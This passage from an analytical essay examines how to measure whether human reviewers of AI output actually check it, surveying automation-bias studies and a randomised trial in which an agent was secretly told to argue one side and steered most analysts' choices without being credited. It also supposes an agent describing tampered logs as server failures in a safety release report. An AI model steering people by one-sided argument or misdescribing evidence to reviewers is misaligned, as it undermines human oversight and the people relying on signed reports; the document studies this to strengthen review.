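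The MRI result is the most interesting one for sign-off. When the AI was right and the radiologists were wrong, they were far more likely to keep their answer than to switch. Campagner and colleagues treat this as a fault that better information about the AI might correct, and they are right if the aim is accurate diagnosis. But a hospital that wanted a second opinion on the AI would value how rarely these radiologists changed their answers, because they were right in 79% of cases by themselves and the AI was right in 80%.

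The paper also reports a score for "appropriate influence", which compares appropriate reliance with what chance would produce. The radiologists scored −0.59, far below chance. The score is probably this low partly because a radiologist who is already right and fully confident gets no credit when the AI agrees with her, since her confidence can't rise any further.

The MRI index of 0.00 also needs caution, because the paper gives values between 0.03 and 0.18 for every subgroup of the same radiologists. Participants in all four studies gave a first answer, which may have reduced the AI's influence, and the authors did not correct for the many comparisons they ran. The paper is stronger evidence that agreement and influence can differ than it is of the exact size of the influence in any specialty.

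### Randomly assigned leans

Researchers can avoid asking for a first answer if they vary the model instead. For each participant, a coin toss decides whether the model favours option A or option B, which is its assigned lean. The flip rate is then:

flip rate = share choosing A when the model leans to A − share choosing A when it leans to B

If 80% choose A when the model leans to A and 30% choose A when it leans to B, the flip rate is 50 percentage points. Because a coin toss sets the lean, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the gap between them estimates the lean's effect. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes this for Anthropic's trial.

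If nobody reacts against the model, the 50 points are the share of people who follow its lean. The 30% who choose A when the model leans to B would choose A either way, and the 20% who choose B when it leans to A would choose B either way. The other 50% follow the model, so half of the decisions would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

The flip rate is only a minimum for the share of choices the coin decides, because some people may be contrarians, who do the opposite of what the model urges. If 10% of people are contrarians, the 30% who choose A when the model leans to B consist of that 10% and another 20% who always choose A. For 80% to choose A when the model leans to A, 60% must be followers. The coin would then decide the choices of both followers and contrarians, or 70% of the total, although the flip rate is still 50 points.

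The flip rate is lower than the share of people who went along with the model, because some of them would have chosen that option anyway. In the example, 80% went with the model when it leaned to A and 70% when it leaned to B, an average of 75%. If the model had no effect at all, the average would be 50%. The two figures are linked by a simple rule:

flip rate = 2 × (average share going with the model) − 100%

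Doubling 75% and subtracting 100 gives 50 points. The same rule connects two results from the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, in which analysts went with the agent's lean in 86% of analytical decisions and the flip rate was 72 points.

This method suits judgment calls because it works where nobody knows the right answer. But it is a form of the counterfactual test, so it can't assess a single analyst or separate deference from persuasion. It also needs fairly large groups. With 25 people under each lean, the 50 points in the example would have a margin of error of about 24 points.

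The flip rate also misses any influence that is the same under both leans. Suppose one version of the agent argues for excluding the 40 discarded trials and the other for including them, but both describe the trials as server failures. If every analyst believes this description and then decides for herself whether to exclude the trials, the flip rate is zero, even though the agent shaped what they all believe happened in those trials.

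### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone places in the material to see whether the reviewer catches it. The measure is the miss rate:

miss rate = seeded errors that the reviewer passes / all seeded errors

Airport security routinely uses this method, which it calls threat image projection. Software inserts an image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray picture of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that the threat was artificial. Real bombs are so rare that a screener could miss every one for years without anyone noticing, so the inserted images give supervisors many cases where they know the right answer.

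For release reports, a tester could replace some of the 40 logs with logs that show tampering and leave the agent's text unchanged. Only an analyst who opened the logs could then notice the tampering.

A perfect score proves less than it seems to. Suppose the analyst catches all 60 seeded errors in a test. If her true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *m*)^60. At a miss rate of 5% that is 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so a reviewer who misses one error in 20 would still get a perfect score about once in 22 attempts. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which the chance is exactly 5%:

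1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of errors caught, here 3/60, or 5%. To get it below 1%, the analyst would have to catch 299 errors in a row. If she misses one of the 60, the bound rises to 7.7%.

The bound applies to whoever took the test. If six analysts catch 10 errors each, the 60 catches help estimate the team's average miss rate, but each analyst's own 10 catches only bound her miss rate at 26%.

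Testers also need reports without errors, since an analyst who rejects every report misses no errors. If she signs 95% of the sound reports and her miss rate is at most 4.9%, the likelihood ratio of her signature is at least about 19. That is far higher than the ratio for any reviewer in the earlier examples, and an organisation could run this test.

But the figure holds only for errors like the planted ones. Planting sixty wrong totals doesn't test whether an analyst can question an exclusion rule, and plain slips are much easier to plant than bad judgment calls. Reviewers may also be more alert if they know about the planted errors, or if these come more often than real ones. When two options are both defensible, there is no error to plant. KIberblick makes a similar point about software design choices, such as which library to use: a reviewer who looks only for errors won't notice that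 an agent pushed for one option, because the resulting decision isn't wrong.

### Traces of the work

All the methods so far except the agreement rate need either an experiment or a comparison answer. Records of how the reviewer worked are available for a single report. The most common records are the time she spent, the sources she opened and the wording her text shares with the model's.

These records are better evidence of what an analyst didn't review than of what she did. If the discarded trials have a 60-page appendix and she had it open for four minutes, she didn't read it. If she opened 2 of the 40 logs, she can't have checked the other 38 herself, and her share of sources opened is 5%. But an hour with the appendix on screen doesn't show that she read it, and opening all 40 logs doesn't show that she understood them. If she knows the system records her time, she can also leave the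 window open while she does something else.

Shared wording can link a reviewer's reasons to the model. One simple measure is the share of all five-word sequences in her text that also appear in the model's:

shared wording = five-word sequences found in both texts / five-word sequences in the reviewer's text

A 50-word justification contains 46 overlapping five-word sequences. If 23 of them also appear in the agent's report, the shared wording is 50%. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two people who describe the same tests independently will use many of the same technical phrases. A fair baseline would be the overlap between the agent's report and a justification written by someone who never saw the report.

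People can also adopt a model's argument and restate it in their own words, so researchers may have to compare reasons as well as phrases. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that 77% of their participants repeated the agent's talking points when they justified their choices, while only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The repetition was evidence of an influence that most participants didn't mention. It doesn't show whether they weighed an argument before repeating it, because a participant who was persuaded and one who deferred to the agent could give the same justification.

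### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on what a manager or researcher wants to know and what records or experiments are available.

| Method | Question it answers | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or override rate | How often do the reviewer and the model give the same verdict? | Both verdicts | Whether the model changed anything |
| Weight of advice, switch fraction or influence index | How far did the reviewer move after seeing the model's answer? | A first answer from the reviewer | Why she moved, and how she would behave if nobody asked for a first answer |
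| Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | Did she accept right advice and resist wrong advice? | A first answer and the correct answer | Anything without a known answer |
| Flip rate | How many choices depended on which side the model took? | A random lean and a group of reviewers | Influence common to both leans, and whether followers were persuaded |
| Seeded errors | How many errors of a known kind would she pass? | Planted errors and sound reports | Errors unlike the planted ones |
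| Traces of work | Could she have done the checking that her signature implies? | Activity records or her written reasons | Whether she thought about what she opened |

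## How often do reviewers accept a model's wrong answer?

Published estimates of how often people accept an AI's wrong answer run from 7% to about 80%. Much of the spread arises because researchers divide by different totals, though reviewers and tasks also differ. The rate matters because the sign-off calculation uses it as *b*, the share of wrong analyses that a reviewer signs.

### Students and pilots

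The first controlled tests came from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer.

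*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report from the same line of research, found that people performed modestly better with the aid on events where it made no error. It also compared identical events with and without the aid, and concluded that people missed problems because they had the aid, not because they were generally complacent.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran a similar test with professional pilots. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect, which suggests that a signature alone may not make reviewers careful. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected readings that had never appeared, so a reviewer's honest account of what she checked could be wrong.

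### Puzzles with a chatbot

For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. They used puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

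In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven puzzles alone, and another 238 could choose to consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was right and 31.5% right when it was wrong, which is 25 points above and 14 points below the group without it.

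People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time, or 73.2% across all three experiments combined. Because people often left the chat closed, they adopted its wrong answer on only about 42% of all the puzzles where it would have given one.

Many of these people would have been wrong anyway, since the chatbot made the same errors that people make by themselves. The 14-point loss is an average over everyone with access to the chatbot, including those who didn't open it for that puzzle. If its errors harmed only those who did, their accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). People adopted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they consulted, but by this estimate they gave only about 27 fewer right answers than they would have without the chatbot.

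People followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. If following an answer counts as signing it, the likelihood ratio for a signature is 92.7/79.8, or 1.16. With a model that is right 90% of the time, a signature would raise a reader's probability that the answer is right from 90% to 91.3%.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, they got 33% right, compared with 47% for people with unlimited time. But the two groups followed wrong advice about equally often, 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

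Money and feedback had more effect. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They followed wrong advice 58% of the time, compared with 80% in the other group, and followed right advice slightly more often. Their likelihood ratio was 1.6, compared with 1.1 in the other group.

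The chatbot's errors still lowered people's scores considerably. With rewards and feedback, people solved 64% of puzzles without the chatbot and 45% when it was wrong. Without either incentive or feedback, the figures were 42% and 31%. The loss was no smaller in the first group, because people who could have solved more puzzles alone had more right answers to lose. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. That matters because an employer can pay the analyst for careful work, but nobody can tell her a minute after she signs a release report whether the system is safe.

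The puzzles were designed to mislead people, and the participants were volunteers with little at stake. These rates are therefore probably a better guide to quick decisions on tricky questions than to careful professional review.

### Wrong advice to doctors

The lowest figure, 7%, comes from the pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues used to illustrate automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had the 28 experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells.

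The 7% is the share of all 560 estimates made with the AI in which experts gave up a correct assessment for a wrong one (38 cases). This can happen only when the expert starts out right and the AI is wrong, but the 560 also include every other combination. If a quarter of the estimates met both conditions, experts gave up their correct answer in 27% of the cases where they could have.

Whether an estimate crosses a threshold is also a crude measure of influence. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (0.44). The AI's weight was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert had been and 0.30 when it was further away, so the experts could partly tell good advice from bad, but bad advice still influenced their estimates.

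A weight of 0.30 can be enough to change a decision. For an expert who first said 20% and then saw a worse AI estimate of 40%, the fitted model predicts a final answer of about 27%. That is closer to the expert's first estimate than to the AI's, but it moves the sample from unsuitable to suitable for the DNA test. A release decision that depends on whether a failure rate exceeds a limit could change in the same way.

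The experts made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown. The countdown raised the weight they gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48, a sign of stronger anchoring. The AI led them from a right answer to a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times out of 280 in each condition. In those cases, the average error was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases, these averages could easily change in a larger study.

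Overall, the AI made the experts more accurate. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. The experiment had no group that made both sets of estimates unaided, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary variation between two readings of the same image.

A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors recruited in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

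Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given error-free ones scored 84.9%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, and the second group's in 90.5%. The first group's recommendations contained errors in only half the cases, so if the errors affected only those cases, they lowered accuracy in them by about 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among doctors who read the bad advice.

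The comparison group also had AI advice, all of it correct, so the trial shows the effect of bad advice relative to good advice. It doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. Every participant had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial doesn't show that the course was useless, only that doctors who had taken it could still be misled by bad advice.

### When the evidence contradicts the AI

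A reviewer who accepts one wrong answer might still notice, after enough cases, that the model is unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with physicians and an invented disease. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

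The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving averages of 70 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50.

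The physicians' own choices helped to hide the AI's error. They left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how often such patients recovered without the drug. Because they treated this group more often, about 65% of it would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other patients. Anyone who compared only these two rates would have concluded that the AI was right.

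The second experiment, with 118 physicians, removed this false confirmation by making 70% of patients recover with or without the drug. The physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the "low sensitivity" patients, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second. They had left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, so they had seen many people recover without the drug.

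Neither experiment included a group that saw no labels or a group that saw labels from a human expert. Some of the overrating in the second experiment has little to do with AI, since people often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway. The gap between the two ratings shows the effect of the labels, but a human expert's labels might have had the same effect.

### People also ignore good advice

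In an experiment described in an interview from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, human fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests that they gave its estimate too little weight.

The best-known case in medicine is a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises the results. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases, some with a language model and some with conventional resources only. The median scores were 76% and 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The physicians who had the model may have rejected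 good answers or asked it poor questions, but neither would make them better at catching bad advice.

People can also express doubts about an AI and still not correct its mistakes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers student work that already had a grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist beside it marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade, and the other half that an AI had.

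When the grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had set the 5, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

The label had a small effect compared with the grade itself. The original grade was 3 points off. When it was too harsh, teachers left roughly half of that error uncorrected, even when they had the right answer in front of them and attributed the grade to a colleague. When it was too lenient, they left more of the error uncorrected.

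Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence". The evidence for this is mixed. Teachers who thought more highly of the grader's ability corrected harsh grades less, but teachers in general rated the AI's ability below a colleague's. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so the ratings may partly justify that choice. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians who considered the AI reliable followed its labels no more than the others did, but in the puzzle experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors.

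### Does expertise protect?

Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues that automation bias is less dangerous among experts because they keep the skills to notice errors. A physician can usually recognise an implausible recommendation that a layperson may have no reason to doubt.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the clearest test, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

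| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

After a wrong suggestion, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the right rating, but even they were wrong more often than right. A hospital that assessed its radiologists only on cases where the AI was right would see almost none of this difference, because the groups' scores in the middle column are nearly the same. If every mistaken rating in the last column copied the AI's suggestion, the likelihood ratio of an approval would be 1.5 for the very experienced group and 1.0 for the inexperienced one.

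In the pathology experiment, too, experts with more than 15 years in the field relied on the AI less than those with under 5 years, by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only two participants had under 5 years of experience. Relying less on the AI isn't always better, since it also means ignoring some good advice.

Expertise seems to protect a reviewer when it gives her a separate way to reach the answer. A radiologist, for example, can read a mammogram without the model's suggestion. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiment knew nothing about the invented disease, so their medical knowledge could not help them judge independently who would respond to the drug. The labels misled them much as they had misled members of the public in an earlier version of the experiment. Their training may even have made them easier to mislead, because most doctors learn to follow established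 classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to.

There is little evidence that familiarity with AI protects reviewers from accepting wrong answers. The doctors tested by Qazi and colleagues had studied the weaknesses of language models and still did worse with flawed advice. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those who were younger, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, and little measurable effect on the others. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the estimates for some groups overlap. Still, an employer shouldn't assume that the analyst who uses AI most is the best person to check its output.

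For the release report, this suggests choosing a reviewer who has run such tests. She might know from experience that servers rarely fail 40 times in 1,000 trials, and so have reason to doubt the agent's account before she opens the logs.

### Is it reasonable to follow a model that is usually right?

Accepting some wrong answers may be a fair price for accepting many right ones. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.3 when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of its answers that are right, access helps on average whenever

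25.2*p* > 14.3(1 − *p*)

which is true for any *p* above 36%. A chatbot that was wrong half the time would still have raised average accuracy from 46% to 51%, because the participants weren't very good at the puzzles themselves.

The participants also had good reason to expect the chatbot to be more accurate than it was. Nobody told them that the researchers had planted errors, and a chatbot rarely gets half of such simple questions wrong in ordinary use. Following it was reasonable given what they knew, so "surrender", Shaw and Nave's word for uncritical acceptance, seems harsh for some of these cases. Shaw and Nave also say that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

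People who kept following the chatbot after feedback showed them its mistakes are harder to defend. But each of them had access to it for only six puzzles, so they had few chances to learn how unreliable it was. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study had 60 cases. The researchers accept that deferring to the labels may have been reasonable when nothing else was known about the disease, but they argue that the recovery rates should at least have changed the physicians' ratings of the drug. This seems right for the second experiment, where the physicians had seen many untreated patients recover.

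A policy that helps people get answers right can still work badly for sign-off, because a manager who asks for a signature wants to know when the model is wrong. Reviewers whose approvals have a likelihood ratio of 1.16 give the manager little information about that, even if they gain from every approval.

The harm an error would do matters too. If 5% of release reports wrongly call a system safe, and a thorough check would catch all of them, the check is worth doing whenever the harm from releasing an unsafe system is more than 20 times the burden of the check. A dangerous system easily meets that condition, so following the agent because it is usually right would be a bad policy even at 95% accuracy.

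### Why the rates differ so much

The headline figures in these studies can't be compared directly because they are shares of different things. Three of the studies include enough data to calculate how much accuracy fell when the advice was wrong instead of right.

| Study | Headline result | What it counts | Accuracy lost with wrong instead of right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 79.8% followed | Puzzles where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong | 40 points |
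| Qazi and colleagues | 14 points lower | Diagnostic scores over six cases, half with flawed advice | About 29 points |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 19.8% to 45.5% right | Mammograms with a wrong suggestion | 37 to 60 points |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% reversed | All estimates made with the AI, whether it was right or wrong | No comparable figure |

The studies differ much less on this measure than the 7% and 80% figures suggest. Part of each gap in the last column is the benefit of right advice, so the column doesn't measure harm alone. In the puzzle experiment, 25 of the 40 points were a gain over working alone and only 14 were a loss.

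Several things could explain the remaining differences. Rosbach and colleagues' experts had already judged every image once without the AI, while the radiologists saw the suggestion from the start. Qazi and colleagues' doctors could use other resources and didn't have to consult the AI. The puzzle chatbot's errors matched people's first instincts, so they should be harder to catch than planted errors that clash with what the reviewer expects.

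Errors were also far more common in these experiments than most reviewers would find at work. The advice was wrong about half the time in the puzzles, half the time in the flawed set of medical cases, and 30% of the time in the main part of the mammogram test. People who see errors that often may become suspicious. A reviewer whose agent is wrong once in a hundred reports may go months without seeing a mistake, and research on automation bias suggests that this would make her less watchful. But she also has more time and more to lose than a volunteer solving a puzzle.

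The answers in these experiments were also fairly easy to check. A participant could solve a puzzle with a little algebra, and the Greek teachers only had to count the ticks on a checklist. To catch the agent's mistake about the 40 discarded trials, the analyst would have to open the logs, know what tampering looks like and doubt an explanation that sounds ordinary.

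## Who decides when several answers are defensible?

The puzzles, scans and diagnoses in these experiments had right answers, so researchers could tell when following the AI was a mistake. Most signed analyses also depend on choices that two competent analysts could make differently without either being wrong, such as what to measure or which cases to include.

Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the most direct test of who makes such choices, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026.

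### Fifty analysts and a farm cooperative

The 50 participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what difference a treatment or programme made. Each acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for members who signed up. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the board's threshold was a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

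Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, which ran the model Claude Opus 4.8. They had to submit an estimate of the service's effect, a confidence interval and a recommendation. To get there, they made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. The recommendation was the fifth decision. Turner lists the options, and the last column gives a plausible case for each:

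| Decision | Options | Why an analyst might choose either |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | The first shows what the land produces, the second whether the extra crop was worth what farms spent on it |
| Comparison method | Levels adjustment, or difference-in-differences | Each corrects for a different weakness in the data |
| Farms covered | The full membership, or enrolled farms only | The board is deciding for all farms, but only enrolled farms have tried the service |
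| Weighting | By production, or equally per farm | The first tracks the cooperative's total crop, the second treats all members alike |
| Recommendation | Roll out, or discontinue | An estimate near the threshold can support either |

The comparison method matters because farms chose whether to enrol, so those that did may have been more productive from the start. Levels adjustment compares the productivity of enrolled and other farms after correcting for measured differences such as size. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group's productivity changed over time. This removes any constant gap between the groups, but it assumes that both would have followed the same trend without the service.

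For each participant, a separate coin toss for each of the five decisions determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent which side to take. According to KIberblick, they also told it to stay honest, leave the data unchanged and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its side. Participants didn't know the agent had been assigned a side.

### What the coin tosses decided

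Participants chose the agent's side in 86% of the analytical decisions. The flip rate was 72 points, so the coin tosses determined at least 72% of these choices.

Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against it, compared with about 7% when the agent agreed with them, so the switching wasn't just people changing their minds as they worked. The 60% probably rests on few cases, though. The agent spoke first in 77% of the 200 analytical decisions, so the participant spoke first in at most about 46, and the agent would have disagreed in about half of those.

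The agent had this influence without deceiving anyone about the data. The researchers, as quoted by KIberblick, attribute the influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about other options.

Everything the agent said in favour of yield per hectare could be true, and so could everything it would have said for the other measure. The flip rate doesn't show how many participants the agent persuaded, but those it did persuade had usually heard only one case and might have found the other just as good.

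The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation, where the flip rate was 17 points (p = 0.069). If the agent's lean had no effect, chance would still produce a result at least this strong about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The lean also seemed to make people 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that clashed with their own estimate, but the evidence for that was weaker (p = 0.110).

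These two results don't rule out that the agent influenced recommendations. With about 25 people under each lean, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 27 points, so a trial of this size could easily miss a real effect of 17 points.

### How the earlier steps settled the recommendation

Participants' earlier choices strongly influenced their final recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the options the agent leaned toward on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

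A single decision can do this. Suppose yields rose from 5.0 to 5.3 tonnes per hectare on enrolled farms and from 4.8 to 5.0 on other farms, and that correcting for farm size makes no difference.

| Method | Comparison | Estimated effect | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels adjustment | 5.3 tonnes against 5.0 | 6% | Roll out |
| Difference-in-differences | A gain of 0.3 tonnes against a gain of 0.2 | About 2% | Discontinue |

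Levels adjustment gives an estimate of 6%, well above the board's threshold, so an analyst who chose it would recommend a rollout without further persuasion. Difference-in-differences gives an estimate below the threshold. An agent that argued only about which comparison method to use would therefore still have determined the recommendation.

Weighting can have the same effect. Suppose the service raises yields by 6% on small farms and does nothing for large ones. Large farms make up 10% of the members but grow 60% of the crop. The average gain is 5.4% if every farm counts equally and 2.4% if farms are weighted by production.

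The influence also adds up across decisions. If participants followed each lean 86% of the time, independently of the others, about 55% of them (0.86^4) would have followed all four and used a method determined entirely by coin tosses.

The 82% figure needs some caution. Four leans can combine in 16 ways, which leaves about three participants per combination. A rule that predicted the most common recommendation for each combination among these same participants would be right nearly three-quarters of the time even if the leans had no effect. A rule set in advance from the farm data would not have this advantage. The general mechanism is less open to doubt, because the estimate depends on the method as a matter of arithmetic.

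The release report also involves this kind of choice. Suppose the 960 trials the agent kept cover 24 scenarios with 40 trials each, and all 3 failures happened in the same scenario. The failure rate is 0.3% across all trials and 7.5% in the worst scenario, and an analyst could defend either as the headline figure. If the employer's limit is 1%, whoever picks the figure decides whether the system passes. The analyst could check every calculation and still sign a verdict that depends on a choice she never considered.

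### What participants said afterwards

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick adds that nobody suspected the agent's position had been fixed in advance, and that people who always followed it were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

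The 52% weren't necessarily mistaken, because a participant could understand and defend a choice the coin toss had decided. Some might also have given the same arguments without the agent, though that explains the nearly verbatim passages less well.

Participants who didn't mention the agent may not have been hiding anything, since they were explaining why a choice was right, not where they got the idea. But a manager reading these justifications would have found sensible reasons and usually no sign that an agent had supplied them. The writers' confidence wouldn't have helped the manager tell, because those who had followed the agent every time were just as confident as the others.

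### The agent also prevented serious mistakes

IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. The cooperative's board should prefer an analysis whose judgment calls were made by coin toss to one that probably contains a serious flaw.

A signature on an agent-assisted analysis can therefore be better evidence that the work is technically sound while being worse evidence that a person made the judgment calls. A manager who sees the flaw rate fall could easily conclude that review is working well in general.

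The size of the benefit may depend on how people use the agent. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science test for job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the output, and they completed less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have delegated more, which could explain some of the invalid solutions. Still, the result is a reason not to expect a 6% flaw rate on every task.

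Expertise helped less in the farm trial. According to IT之家, research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to the agent's influence. With 50 participants, only a large difference would have shown up. But expertise may also matter less here because it helps people notice invalid solutions, and both options in these decisions were valid.

### How far does the result carry?

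The agent had instructions to argue for one side, which agents don't usually have. The 86% may therefore overstate how often analysts follow an agent that only mentions a preference. But an ordinary agent might write its code around one option without saying there was a choice, and analysts can hardly object to a choice they haven't noticed. The trial doesn't show what they do in that case.

All the results come from a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. Someone who had worked for a real cooperative for ten years would probably have had an opinion about yield per hectare before opening the data, and would also have had to live with the consequences of the recommendation.

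The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop people from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the best result. The late registration can't explain the main finding. Even if all 17 had followed the agent on every decision, the other 33 must have followed it about 79% of the time to bring the average to 86%, which corresponds to a flip rate of 58 points. Late registration is a bigger concern for the 82% prediction because it came from an exploratory analysis.

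### Is it reasonable to go along?

If two options are equally good, an analyst seems to lose nothing by letting the agent pick one. She can spend the time she saves on questions that have right answers.

Ignoring the agent would not have made the analysis neutral either. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* describes a study in which researchers who were for or against immigration analysed identical survey data, and their findings tended to match their prior beliefs. Without an agent, participants would have relied on their own habits and preferences, which, unlike a coin toss, can favour the conclusion they hope for.

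This defence works for each decision on its own, but not for the analysis as a whole. An analyst may have no preference between two comparison methods, but the board cares a great deal whether the answer is 6% or 2%. If the conclusion depends on a choice that could reasonably go either way, the board needs to know that. Turner similarly holds that anyone who puts their name on an analysis should be able to explain how the conclusions might change under the alternatives.

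Agents make this standard easier to meet. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and an agent can run all of them quickly. If 15 of the 16 clear the board's threshold, it hardly matters who made the choices. If only 8 do, the analyst should report that the data don't settle the question, whichever version she prefers.

Some of the choices arguably belonged to the board. Whether the cooperative should aim for more crop per hectare or more crop for its money depends on what its members want. Whether a small farm should count as much as a large one is partly a question of fairness. The board could have settled both before anyone analysed the data, so that neither the analyst nor the agent had to decide.

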